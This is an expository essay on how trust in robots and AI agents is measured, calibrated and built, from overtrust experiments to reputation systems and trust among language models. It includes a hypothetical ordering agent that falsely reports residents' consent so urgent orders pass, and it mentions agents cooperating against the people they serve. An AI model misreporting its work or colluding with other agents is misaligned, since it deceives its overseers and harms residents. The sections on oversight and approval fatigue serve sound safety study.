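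*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the scale's developers validated it on written descriptions, so it may not work well when people meet a robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used the scale with a small humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. After the robot tried to violate people's trust, their moral trust fell sharply, while their trust in its performance did not change significantly. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the change in performance trust was close to significant, and technical problems left only 14 usable participants.

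### A competent but dishonest agent

None of these measures, as described so far, would alert the manager to the three false reports. The agent's success rate for orders is still 1 and its expected reliability 0.99. If the nurses spend six minutes an hour checking its drafts, Taddeo's formula still gives 0.512, and the score will rise if the agent's reassuring reports lead them to check less. In Tavani's scheme, the agent's ability to weigh privacy would put it at a high level whether or not it tells the truth. The nurses would probably also rate it sincere, because they believed what it told them.

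Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case of this sort from eBay. Three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805, and two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Suppose the nurses find out about the false reports and give the agent 6.5 for both reliability and capability, 2 for ethics and 1 for sincerity. The average is 4. A clumsy but honest agent that scored 4 on everything would have the same average, but the manager should treat the two agents differently. She could let the clumsy one draft orders for a nurse to correct, but the dishonest one may give the nurse false information to use when correcting its orders. She therefore needs to see the score for each dimension separately.

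She can also extend Taddeo's idea of a score for each kind of goal by treating truthful reporting as a goal. Suppose she compares 20 of the agent's reports with what residents and suppliers tell her, and finds that 17 were true. The beta formula gives 18/22, or 0.82, which is far below the 0.99 for orders. She should also examine the three false reports. If the agent were merely careless, it would sometimes report that a resident had refused when the resident had agreed. If all three errors allowed an urgent order to go through, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

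Dishonesty also affects the other scores if they depend on what the agent reports about itself. The 98 orders still count because a pharmacist checked them. If the manager had taken the successes from the agent's own log, she would have to check those orders before using any of the formulas.

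## How do people raise and lower their trust in machines?

When the manager tells the nurses about the agent's three false reports, they should put much less trust in what it tells them about residents, but trust its stock orders about as much as before. Experimenters have looked for this kind of adjustment by making machines fail on purpose. People respond to the failures, but a machine's manner or the pressure of the situation can matter more.

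### Calibration

Much of the vocabulary here comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who adapted Mayer's model of trust to automation in 2004. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust leads people to misuse a machine by relying on it for things it does badly, while undertrust leads them to leave a good machine unused. As Baltes and colleagues explain, Lee and See also distinguished resolution (how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes) from specificity (how closely trust depends on the particular system and situation).

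A nurse can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the agent gets 99 in 100 stock orders right but only 91 in 100 substitutions, and handles equal numbers of each. A nurse who is 95% sure of each decision is exactly right on average, but she trusts the agent too little with orders and too much with substitutions. If a software update then makes the agent worse at orders and she stays 95% sure, her trust also has poor resolution.

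### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they had 42 volunteers, most of them college students, follow a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. Some volunteers saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

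When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had used to enter. All of them followed it, "no matter how well it had performed previously", Robinette reported. He had expected those who had seen it fail to ignore it. People questioned its directions only when it also made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

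The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also considered some less alarming explanations. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. The researchers also observed people's behavior, which is an imperfect guide to their confidence. A volunteer might have lost most of her confidence in the robot and still followed it, reasoning that a machine built for emergencies could know where the fire was even if it got lost on the way to meetings. That reasoning doesn't explain the people who headed for the blocked room, since they could see the error.

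In the team's earlier simulations, where nobody felt any danger, people had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* offers a possible explanation, which is that feeling endangered may increase overtrust because people shift responsibility onto the robot. Later simulations suggest that people do take mistakes into account. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports an online experiment in which a robot either led participants all the way to an exit or only pointed them towards the next robot. These are the shares who followed:

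| What the participant had seen | Robot leads the way | Robot points the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd running the other way | under 12% | 3% |

With no crowd, a mistake reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points. A crowd going the other way reduced it by 30, and pointing instead of leading would have reduced it by 48. Far more people therefore followed a robot that had made a mistake but led the way than a faultless one that pointed. Some of this may be sensible, because it's easier to follow someone than to remember directions, but the robot's record was still one of the weaker influences on what people did.

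People follow robots much more often in real buildings. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting people and had robots guide them to a distant, less familiar exit. Across several conditions, about 95% of the 112 people followed. Wagner, who worked on all of these experiments, says that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success. The table is therefore better evidence about which influences matter than about how many people would follow a faulty robot in a fire.

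### Advice from a robot that guesses

The evacuees had at least seen the robot at work. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested what people do when they can't tell how good a robot is. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot, which had said it could process images but might make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

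When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance. If their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the rest, they must have given up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so their own memory still had some influence.

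Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and by the definition of calibration they are right, because the robot's advice was worthless. But the participants weren't foolish to trust it, since their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100 and the robot was apparently built for the job. Their one clue was how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72% of the time will disagree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in about a third of cases, so disagreement in half of all cases suggests that the adviser is guessing. Twelve trials are too few to establish this, but a nurse who works with an ordering agent for a year could count the disagreements.

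### Voice, human likeness and agreement

Because the robot's advice was random, the same research can separate the effect of its appearance from that of its performance. In the first experiment, half the participants met a life-sized physical robot and half saw it projected on a screen. Those who met the physical robot thought it slightly more intelligent, but they were no more likely to change their answers. In a second experiment, with virtual robots only, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. These small differences don't support the common fear that a human face is enough to make people obey. However, Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the robot in their first experiment was already so humanlike that a physical body could add little.

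Voice and expression seem to affect trust more. Earlier studies found that emotional expressiveness, a varied voice and eye contact increase trust in social robots, and a natural style of communication appears to increase trust in virtual assistants too. In one of these studies, people judged a robot that made an obvious error and reacted to it with humanlike emotion to be more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no error. The participants may have taken the reaction as a sign that the robot understood its situation. If so, they treated it as evidence of competence, although a programmer can add a dismayed voice without making the robot any more competent.

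A machine's agreement can also make people more confident in their own judgment, an effect that's easy to overlook because agreement feels like confirmation. When the robot agreed with participants in the drone simulation, they kept their answers 98.8% of the time and became about 16% more confident in them, even though the agreement was random and carried no information. An ordering agent that usually endorses whatever a nurse proposes could likewise make her feel that someone has checked her work.

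An explanation can be evidence of how trustworthy a machine is, or only a cue to trust it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained itself. Baltes and colleagues note that in other studies explanations often reduce trust, which is the right result when the explanations reveal errors. But people sometimes trust a system merely because it seems to have explained something.

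Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, offered no reasons for them. Researchers had people ask it moral questions, some through a humanlike robot and others through a web page, and then judge its moral competence and trustworthiness. Both versions scored high on moral competence, but participants faulted them for not justifying their decisions. Participants still considered Delphi trustworthy but were hesitant about relying on such systems in future.

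The high scores are hard to interpret because people usually check a moral verdict against their own opinion, so a participant who rated Delphi competent may mostly have found that it agreed with her. Her hesitation to rely on it seems reasonable, since someone who has seen only its verdicts has little idea what it would decide in a case she didn't try. Delphi's users said they trusted it but held back from relying on it, whereas the people in the smoke relied on a robot that had given them no reason to trust it. Experimenters who measure only what people say, or only what they do, would miss one of these problems.

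### Three months with an adviser

People might calibrate their trust better if they had more time. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control exercise. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a talking robot and 21 to a human, and both kinds of adviser gave the same support. At the end, each cadet chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. After the cadet answered again, the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

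The robot had almost exactly as much influence as the human. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. But 28 of these 30 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original answers. Each recommendation probably drew the cadets' attention to something they already cared about. Trust in the adviser's judgement is a less likely explanation, since the adviser had just contradicted itself. In their written explanations, the cadets mentioned outcomes, duties to protect people and their own values, as well as trust in their teammate.

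The experiment can't show whether three months with the robot raised or lowered the cadets' trust, because nobody gave them the dilemma at the start. It does show that knowing a robot for a long time doesn't make its moral advice harmless, or any easier to resist than a person's.

### How users supervise a coding agent

People who use an agent at work see far more of its conduct than volunteers in experiments do, and they can change how closely they watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%.

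Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, though part of the increase occurs because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by saying no, and so rarely needs to interrupt it. The interruption rate also doesn't show how closely experienced users watched the other 91% of turns, or whether they watched them at all.

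Anthropic gives other reasons for caution. The default settings encouraged new users to approve each step, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Code is also unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not hold for work that is harder to check. People who reach 750 sessions have not abandoned the agent, so they probably liked it more than average from the start.

Anthropic's later analysis, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that users who understood the task better delegated more. It covered about 400,000 sessions and used the company's own model to rate each user's expertise in the task. An instruction from a novice typically set off about 5 actions by the agent, and one from an expert about 12. By the strictest measure, sessions succeeded 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. The people who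 delegate most therefore seem to be those best able to notice a mistake. But experts also write more precise instructions, which can produce a long run of work whether or not the expert trusts the agent.

### Earned trust, habit or fatigue?

If users switched to automatic approval because the agent had earned their trust, we would expect them to switch sooner for tasks it does well and switch back after a serious failure. If they switched out of habit, automatic approvals would rise with the number of sessions, whatever the agent did. If they switched because of fatigue, automatic approvals should rise during a long session and fall after a rest.

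Some evidence is consistent with agents earning trust by performing better. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's own staff gave it doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, these people work for the company that makes the agent, and the agent's own model judged which tasks had succeeded. Data on turn length fit less well. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but they grew smoothly, with no jump when a better model came out. Anthropic interprets this partly as a sign that heavy users were building trust over time. It could equally mean that they were slow to notice improvements, which Lee and See would call low resolution. Turn length also depends on the task and the agent's speed, so neither interpretation is secure.

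The evidence for fatigue is stronger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since nearly all the commands may have been safe. So the company paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

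Fatigue seems to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why five in six testers missed the command even near the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study could do damage. Anthropic was also using the experiment to defend replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

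Even with these doubts about the experiment, a rise in automatic approval is weak evidence of earned trust. Some users, especially experts, have probably learned what the agent does well. Others were probably already approving requests without reading them, so switching to automatic approval reduces their oversight very little. Anthropic could learn more from its logs by checking whether users return to manual approval after the agent does something harmful, and whether they do so only for that kind of task.

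### What this asks of a designer

A designer who wants people's trust to follow the agent's conduct can start with its manner. The ordering agent's cheerful voice would become useful evidence if it became hesitant only when an order was more likely to be wrong. The designer would have to check this against the agent's record, because random hesitation is no more useful than constant cheerfulness.

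It also helps to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. They probably rejected many of the plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections do mean they were reading them. A nurse might likewise pay more attention to one summary of the evening's substitutions, with the unusual ones at the top, than to forty separate requests.

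Another common suggestion is to have people make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. The participants in the drone simulation did this and still gave up more than half of their correct answers when the robot disagreed. They had no way to find out who had been right. In the care home, the nurse could learn this from the pharmacist's verdict on each disputed substitution, as long as somebody passes it on. The manager can also occasionally slip a deliberately wrong order into the queue, making sure it never reaches a supplier, to see whether anyone catches it.

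Nurses also need to keep some judgement that doesn't come from the agent. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased program kept making its errors when they no longer had it, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. A nurse who learned from the agent which blood thinners can replace one another would approve its mistakes about them, however carefully she read them.

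## How do artificial agents come to trust one another?

Nurses decide how closely to watch the ordering agent, and the agent has to decide which other agents to rely on. If the usual supplier runs out of insulin one evening, a dozen suppliers' agents may offer some, and the home's agent may have dealt with only two of them. A reputation system lets it draw on other agents' experience by combining their reports of past conduct into a score.

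### From one agent's experience to a shared score

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes one of the best-known reputation systems. It was designed for file-sharing networks, where strangers' computers sent one another files, some of which were fakes or viruses. Every computer could both supply files and rate its suppliers. The same system would suit a group of care homes whose agents lend one another gloves and dressings.

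Suppose the home's agent has borrowed ten times from Ashgrove's agent, with eight good loans and two bad ones, and four times from Birchwood's, with three good and one bad. It has never dealt with Cedars. EigenTrust would work like this:

1. The agent subtracts bad loans from good ones, which gives 6 for Ashgrove and 2 for Birchwood. A negative result counts as zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so Ashgrove gets 0.75 of its trust and Birchwood 0.25. Since every agent has the same amount of trust to give, none can help its friends by awarding them a million points.
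3. It asks Ashgrove and Birchwood about Cedars, and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. If Ashgrove gives Cedars 0.2 of its own trust and Birchwood gives 0.8, Cedars gets (0.75 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.35.
4. It repeats the calculation with the opinions of the agents that Ashgrove and Birchwood trust, then with those of the agents *they* trust, and so on.

After enough rounds, all the agents arrive at the same scores, no matter whose opinions they started from. These scores are the principal eigenvector of the table of trust shares, which gives EigenTrust its name. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

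The 0.35 is a share of the available trust, not the probability of a good loan. The shares would still add up to 1 if every home lent out torn gloves half the time, so the scores, like Taddeo's threshold, can't show whether any lender is good enough.

Step 3 also assumes that an agent that delivers honestly will report honestly. Kamvar and colleagues think this is likely, and they may be right about people swapping files. The assumption seems much less safe for competing suppliers, because a firm can ship perfect insulin and still lie about its rivals, so truthful reporting needs its own score here too.

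The formula counts a loan from three years ago as much as one from yesterday. eBay, which Kamvar and colleagues cite as a successful reputation system, added up only the ratings from the last six months. This cut-off makes it easier to notice that a supplier has got worse, but it also means that cheating in January no longer counts by August. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor involves a similar compromise.

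### Newcomers, liars and fresh identities

An honest agent that has just joined an EigenTrust network scores zero because nobody has rated it. If everyone borrows only from the agents with the highest scores, it will never get a rating. Other agents can try it out on small loans, accepting that a few will turn out badly. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) gives newcomers more help by combining four kinds of evidence: an agent's own experience of another agent, reports from witnesses, the other agent's role (a licensed pharmacy's agent, say, starts with some trust), and certified references that the other agent brings from earlier partners. These references save an agent from having to find witnesses, but a newcomer has good reason to present only the favourable ones.

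Liars can try to raise their own scores or those of their friends. To stop them from raising their own, Kamvar and colleagues have several other computers calculate each member's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. This requires more messages, and it fails if most of those computers cheat.

Friends who praise one another are harder to stop. Suppose honest agents mistakenly give 5% of their trust to a ring of cheats, who give all of theirs to each other. In each round the ring keeps what it has and gains 5% of everyone else's trust, so it eventually has all of it. Kamvar and colleagues' remedy is to reserve some trust in every round for a few members known to be honest, such as the network's founders. If they reserve a fifth and none of it goes to the ring, the ring's final share *x* satisfies:

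x = 0.8 × [x + 0.05 × (1 − x)]

This gives *x* = 1/6, or about 17%, instead of 100%. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, the system greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of members belonged to a ring. But the founders get a permanent advantage, and everyone depends on their honesty. In this example, if one of five founders secretly belonged to the ring, the ring's share would double to a third.

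Liars can also make false complaints about their rivals. In an EigenTrust network these do limited damage, because an agent can withhold its own trust from a rival but can't cancel trust that others have given. The same limit applies to true complaints. If Cedars lends Birchwood contaminated dressings, Birchwood's agent can stop trusting Cedars, but Cedars keeps whatever trust it gets from everyone else.

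Finally, an agent with a bad reputation can discard its identity and return under a new one. The beta formula starts a new agent at 0.5, so any agent scoring less than that gains by starting again. EigenTrust removes this gain because newcomers score zero and no agent can score lower. Kamvar and colleagues list it as a drawback that these scores don't distinguish a stranger from an agent that has behaved badly, but this is what makes a new identity worthless. It also means that other agents treat honest newcomers like known cheats. Trying out newcomers on small loans helps the honest ones, but it also gives another chance to every cheat with a new name.

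One can instead make identities expensive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that an agent pay a deposit before it starts a task and lose it if a dispute goes against it. They intend this mainly to encourage honest work, but a cheat would also have to pay a new deposit under each new name. A small honest firm might be unable to afford this. The care homes could also admit only agents that belong to registered companies. Members would then lose the anonymity that Kamvar and colleagues wanted to keep, which matters to people sharing files but hardly to a home buying insulin.

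### Three ways to make a language model trusting

Reputation systems give agents a formula for trust, but agents built on language models can also form opinions from what they read, including flattery. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired copies of the same model and tried to make one, the trustor, trust the other. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. In some trials, the copies chatted, sending three messages each. In others, the trustor received a friendly conversation that the researchers had written in advance, or its system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) told it that the two were, for example, long-term collaborators. Other trials combined the system prompt with the chat.

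They then measured trust in three ways:

- An 18-item questionnaire, adapted from one for people in close relationships, asked how dependable and predictable the other agent was and how much faith the trustor had in it.
- In 36 investment games, the trustor chose how much of a budget to risk on the other agent, with budgets of up to $100,000.
- The other agent tried to change the trustor's answers to 434 disputed factual questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. It used the same argument for a given question each time, so only the trust-building varied.

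Every method of building trust made the models easier to persuade. The other measures gave mixed results. GPT-4o and Gemini reported trusting their partners more after a chat, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers hardly changed. Gemini invested more after most kinds of trust-building, but DeepSeek invested less when large sums were at stake. A chat combined with a trusting system prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Across all the variations, the measures were either barely correlated with one another or strongly negatively correlated.

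Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models whether they trust each other may be deceptive, and their results support this. It is less clear that persuasion measured trust, because a friendly conversation may simply make a model more inclined to agree. They suspect the same of the questionnaire answers. Even if persuasion did measure trust, the partner had not earned it, because it had done no work that the trustor could judge. It would therefore be a security flaw if a few pleasant messages from a supplier's agent changed the ordering agent's mind about a substitute.

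### Trust that costs a coin

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) gave agents a record to judge and made them pay to check it. In her game, four agents must escape from a room by submitting a password made of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows only its own puzzle, but it can see which agents endorse an answer to the other puzzles. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check another puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, a random agent dies.

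Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth, D. The other agents had to infer when D was wrong from conflicting endorsements or the death of a teammate. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games, because some models check a lot regardless of who they play with. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

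| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When teammate D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4-mini's smaller reduction could be due to chance. These figures include checks on all teammates, so they measure trust in the team more than trust in D.

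Chen writes that after a partner failed once early on, agents kept checking it much more often than they checked a reliable partner. This is true of Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Sonnet checked both partners equally often. When partner D failed in games 4 and 5 after three good games, Sonnet's checks did rise, to 2.87 per game, and Opus's rose to 2.51.

Models also differed in whom they checked. After D's early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Multiplying these shares by the total number of checks suggests that it checked D nearly three times as often as it did without memory, while checking the team as a whole much less. Opus still aimed about a quarter of its checks at D, so most of its extra checks went to teammates that had made no mistake. In the care home, an agent like Opus might respond to one bad delivery by double-checking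 every supplier.

Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered a lot. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the share was only 24%, although the second failure was more recent. Chen thinks the agents remember a simple story, and that two failures in a row make a better story than two separate ones. The behaviour could also be reasonable. Two bad deliveries in a row from a supplier suggest that something there has broken, whereas two that are months apart may be bad luck.

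GPT-5.1 finished with the most coins in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the fewest, and 99% of its deaths in the games with an unreliable D happened because nobody had submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible doesn't make them safe. She is right that delay can be dangerous, but in her game somebody dies after every round of hesitation, which rewards trust. When an agent is ordering blood thinners, a few hours' delay usually does less harm than the wrong drug. The experiment was also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

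### Agents that know whom to distrust

An agent can judge others correctly and still make poor use of what it knows. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in succession. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but the other four could always have passed a deal acceptable to all of them without its vote.

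After each negotiation, every agent scored how much it trusted each of the others and carried only these scores into the next. The researchers had agents score in three ways: by reporting good and bad conduct for the beta formula to combine, by following a fixed list of criteria, or by choosing their own criteria. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth negotiation, the agents rated the saboteur below every honest party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments.

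But the scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals for either model. They helped when the researchers also told the agents what the scores meant and how to use them in proposals and votes. These are Grok's results in negotiations with one stubborn honest party, using the beta formula where the agents calculated scores:

| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
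|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores, but no advice on using them | 35.5% |
| Random scores, with advice | 55.5% |
| The scores formed without advice, now with advice | 66.0% |
| Scores formed and used with advice | 68.5% |

The fourth row is the most informative because it uses the same scores as the second, so the increase of about 30 percentage points came from using them better. The advice mattered less when the scores contained no information about the saboteur. Gemini, which judged the others more accurately overall, gained at most 16 points, and it had no significant gain in negotiations with two stubborn parties.

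Sarker and colleagues read the agents' private reasoning to find out why so many negotiations failed. Often, one honest agent rejected a good offer to hold out for a better one, and the saboteur rejected it too. The honest agent usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its vote would therefore decide the outcome. Some agents reasoned that the deal would fail whatever they did.

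A care home that gave its agent accurate scores for every supplier could have the same problem. It would also have to tell the agent what to do about a low score, such as get a second quote or call a nurse. The agents in the three experiments never passed their trust scores on to one another, so the experiments test how language models learn from their own dealings, but not how they would handle a rival's false report.

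### Delegation that can be withdrawn

Agents also hand work to one another. The home's agent might ask a wholesaler's agent to find insulin, and the wholesaler's agent might hire a courier's. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed, but not tested, rules for such chains. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as one delegator's private judgement about a particular task. A delegator may decide that a courier with an excellent reputation is still not good enough for a delivery that must stay refrigerated.

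When the task is risky, the agent gets access only to what the task requires and only until the task ends, sometimes with a person's approval. If it passes on part of the task, it can pass on only the access needed for that part. The courier's agent would get the address but not the prescription. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system immediately cancels its access and that of every agent further down the chain.

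Automatic cancellation should limit the damage an untrustworthy agent can do, but it makes false reports more harmful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious client might report failures that never happened to ruin a competitor. Such a client could stop someone else's insulin delivery halfway. A home that used these rules would need a second supplier ready, or a person who could restore access quickly.

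The home's agent usually can't watch the courier, so in Tomašev and colleagues' scheme the wholesaler's agent checks the courier's work and signs a report on it. The home's agent judges how well the wholesaler checks, and holds the wholesaler responsible if the insulin arrives warm. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is true, so the home still needs to test some deliveries itself.

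### Moral trust or prediction?

Nearly all of this is prediction of how a partner will behave. Chen defines trust as checking less because of a partner's record, and makes no claim about trust in its fuller human sense. EigenTrust would give the same score to a supplier that lied about its stock and one whose warehouse had flooded, if both failed to deliver equally often. People who had trusted both suppliers would resent the liar and feel sorry for the other, even if they stopped ordering from both.

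Language models sometimes write as if they cared. Sarker and colleagues' agents discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2% of votes when they had no trust scores, but Grok did so in over 90% when it had them, and one agent wrote that low trust meant doubting the proposer's "good faith". But the researchers had labelled the scores as trust, which invites this sort of language, and Buyl and colleagues found that what models say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. Someone who defines motives by their role in behaviour might still see the beginnings of moral trust here, but should at least want evidence that an agent treats a lie differently from an accident when both predict the same chance of failure.

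Agents may only need to predict each other's behaviour to lend gloves. The greater difficulty is that agents can be reliable partners to one another while failing the people they work for. Published reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describe agents cooperating against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. A reputation system could encourage a milder version of this in the care home. Suppliers' agents would probably find an ordering agent convenient if it sent diagnoses and birth dates as soon as they asked, and might rate it above one that stopped to consult a nurse. The manager should therefore give little weight to a score based only on other agents' ratings, and make sure that complaints from residents and nurses also count towards an agent's score.

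## What must a machine be able to do to learn and discuss norms?

Complaints from residents and nurses can lower the ordering agent's score, but the agent's conduct improves only if it can work out which norm it broke. Normative competence is the ability to find out which norms a group holds and to act on them in new cases. An agent with this ability could learn that residents want to approve each new pharmacy, and then wait for their approval before dealing with a new optician. If people also revise their norms by arguing about them, the agent must be able to explain what it did and respond sensibly when someone objects.

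### Malle and Scheutz's five elements

In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements. Ordinary people expect these of one another, and Malle and Scheutz think people will expect at least some of them from robots. They don't claim to define "true" moral competence.

| Element | What it involves | In the care home |
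|---|---|---|
| Norms | Knowing which norms apply where, and which matter more | The agent may give a diagnosis to an ambulance crew but not to a delivery driver |
| Moral vocabulary | Words for norms, violations and responses to violations | It distinguishes a leak from an authorised disclosure, and an excuse from a justification |
| Moral cognition and affect | Noticing violations and judging who is to blame | It notices that a supplier passed on a diagnosis, and asks whether this was deliberate |
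| Moral decision and action | Letting norms limit its own plans | It waits for a resident's approval although the pharmacy would ship sooner without it |
| Moral communication | Criticising, explaining, excusing, apologising | It tells the nurse why the order is late and takes in her reply |

Human norms are hard to copy because they depend on context, change constantly and have no fixed order of importance. In elder care, for example, respect for residents is an abstract value, protecting their privacy is one way to show it, and withholding birth dates from unapproved pharmacies is a concrete rule that serves privacy. When a resident collapses, speed matters more than privacy for an hour or so before the usual order returns. Malle and Scheutz thought AI could handle such norms in a restricted setting, such as home care for the elderly. But in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm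 Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) still found no solid computational model of how people store, activate and learn norms.

To judge blame, a machine must detect a violation and work out whether it was intentional. About 75% of people think a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying does so intentionally. If they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, the same act looks like an accident. An agent that could make this distinction would treat a supplier that lied about its stock differently from one whose warehouse flooded, which a reputation score can't do. Malle and Scheutz doubt that the agent would need feelings to judge blame, though they think people would be upset if it described a serious wrong too coldly.

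They also distinguish two kinds of explanation. An agent that broke a norm on purpose owes people a reason that might justify it, such as "The ambulance crew needed it." An agent that broke a norm by accident should give the cause, such as "I confused two residents with the same surname." If the agent instead gives a reason for an accident, the nurse will argue about that reason and the mix-up will happen again.

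Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent that has some rights and obligations and can be blamed, if they think it has norms and at least one of the other four elements. This is a hypothesis about how people react, and its condition is easy to meet. A program with norms and a moral vocabulary would meet it even if it never acted on either. People do blame robots, both in imagined scenarios and in person, but this doesn't show that the robots are competent.

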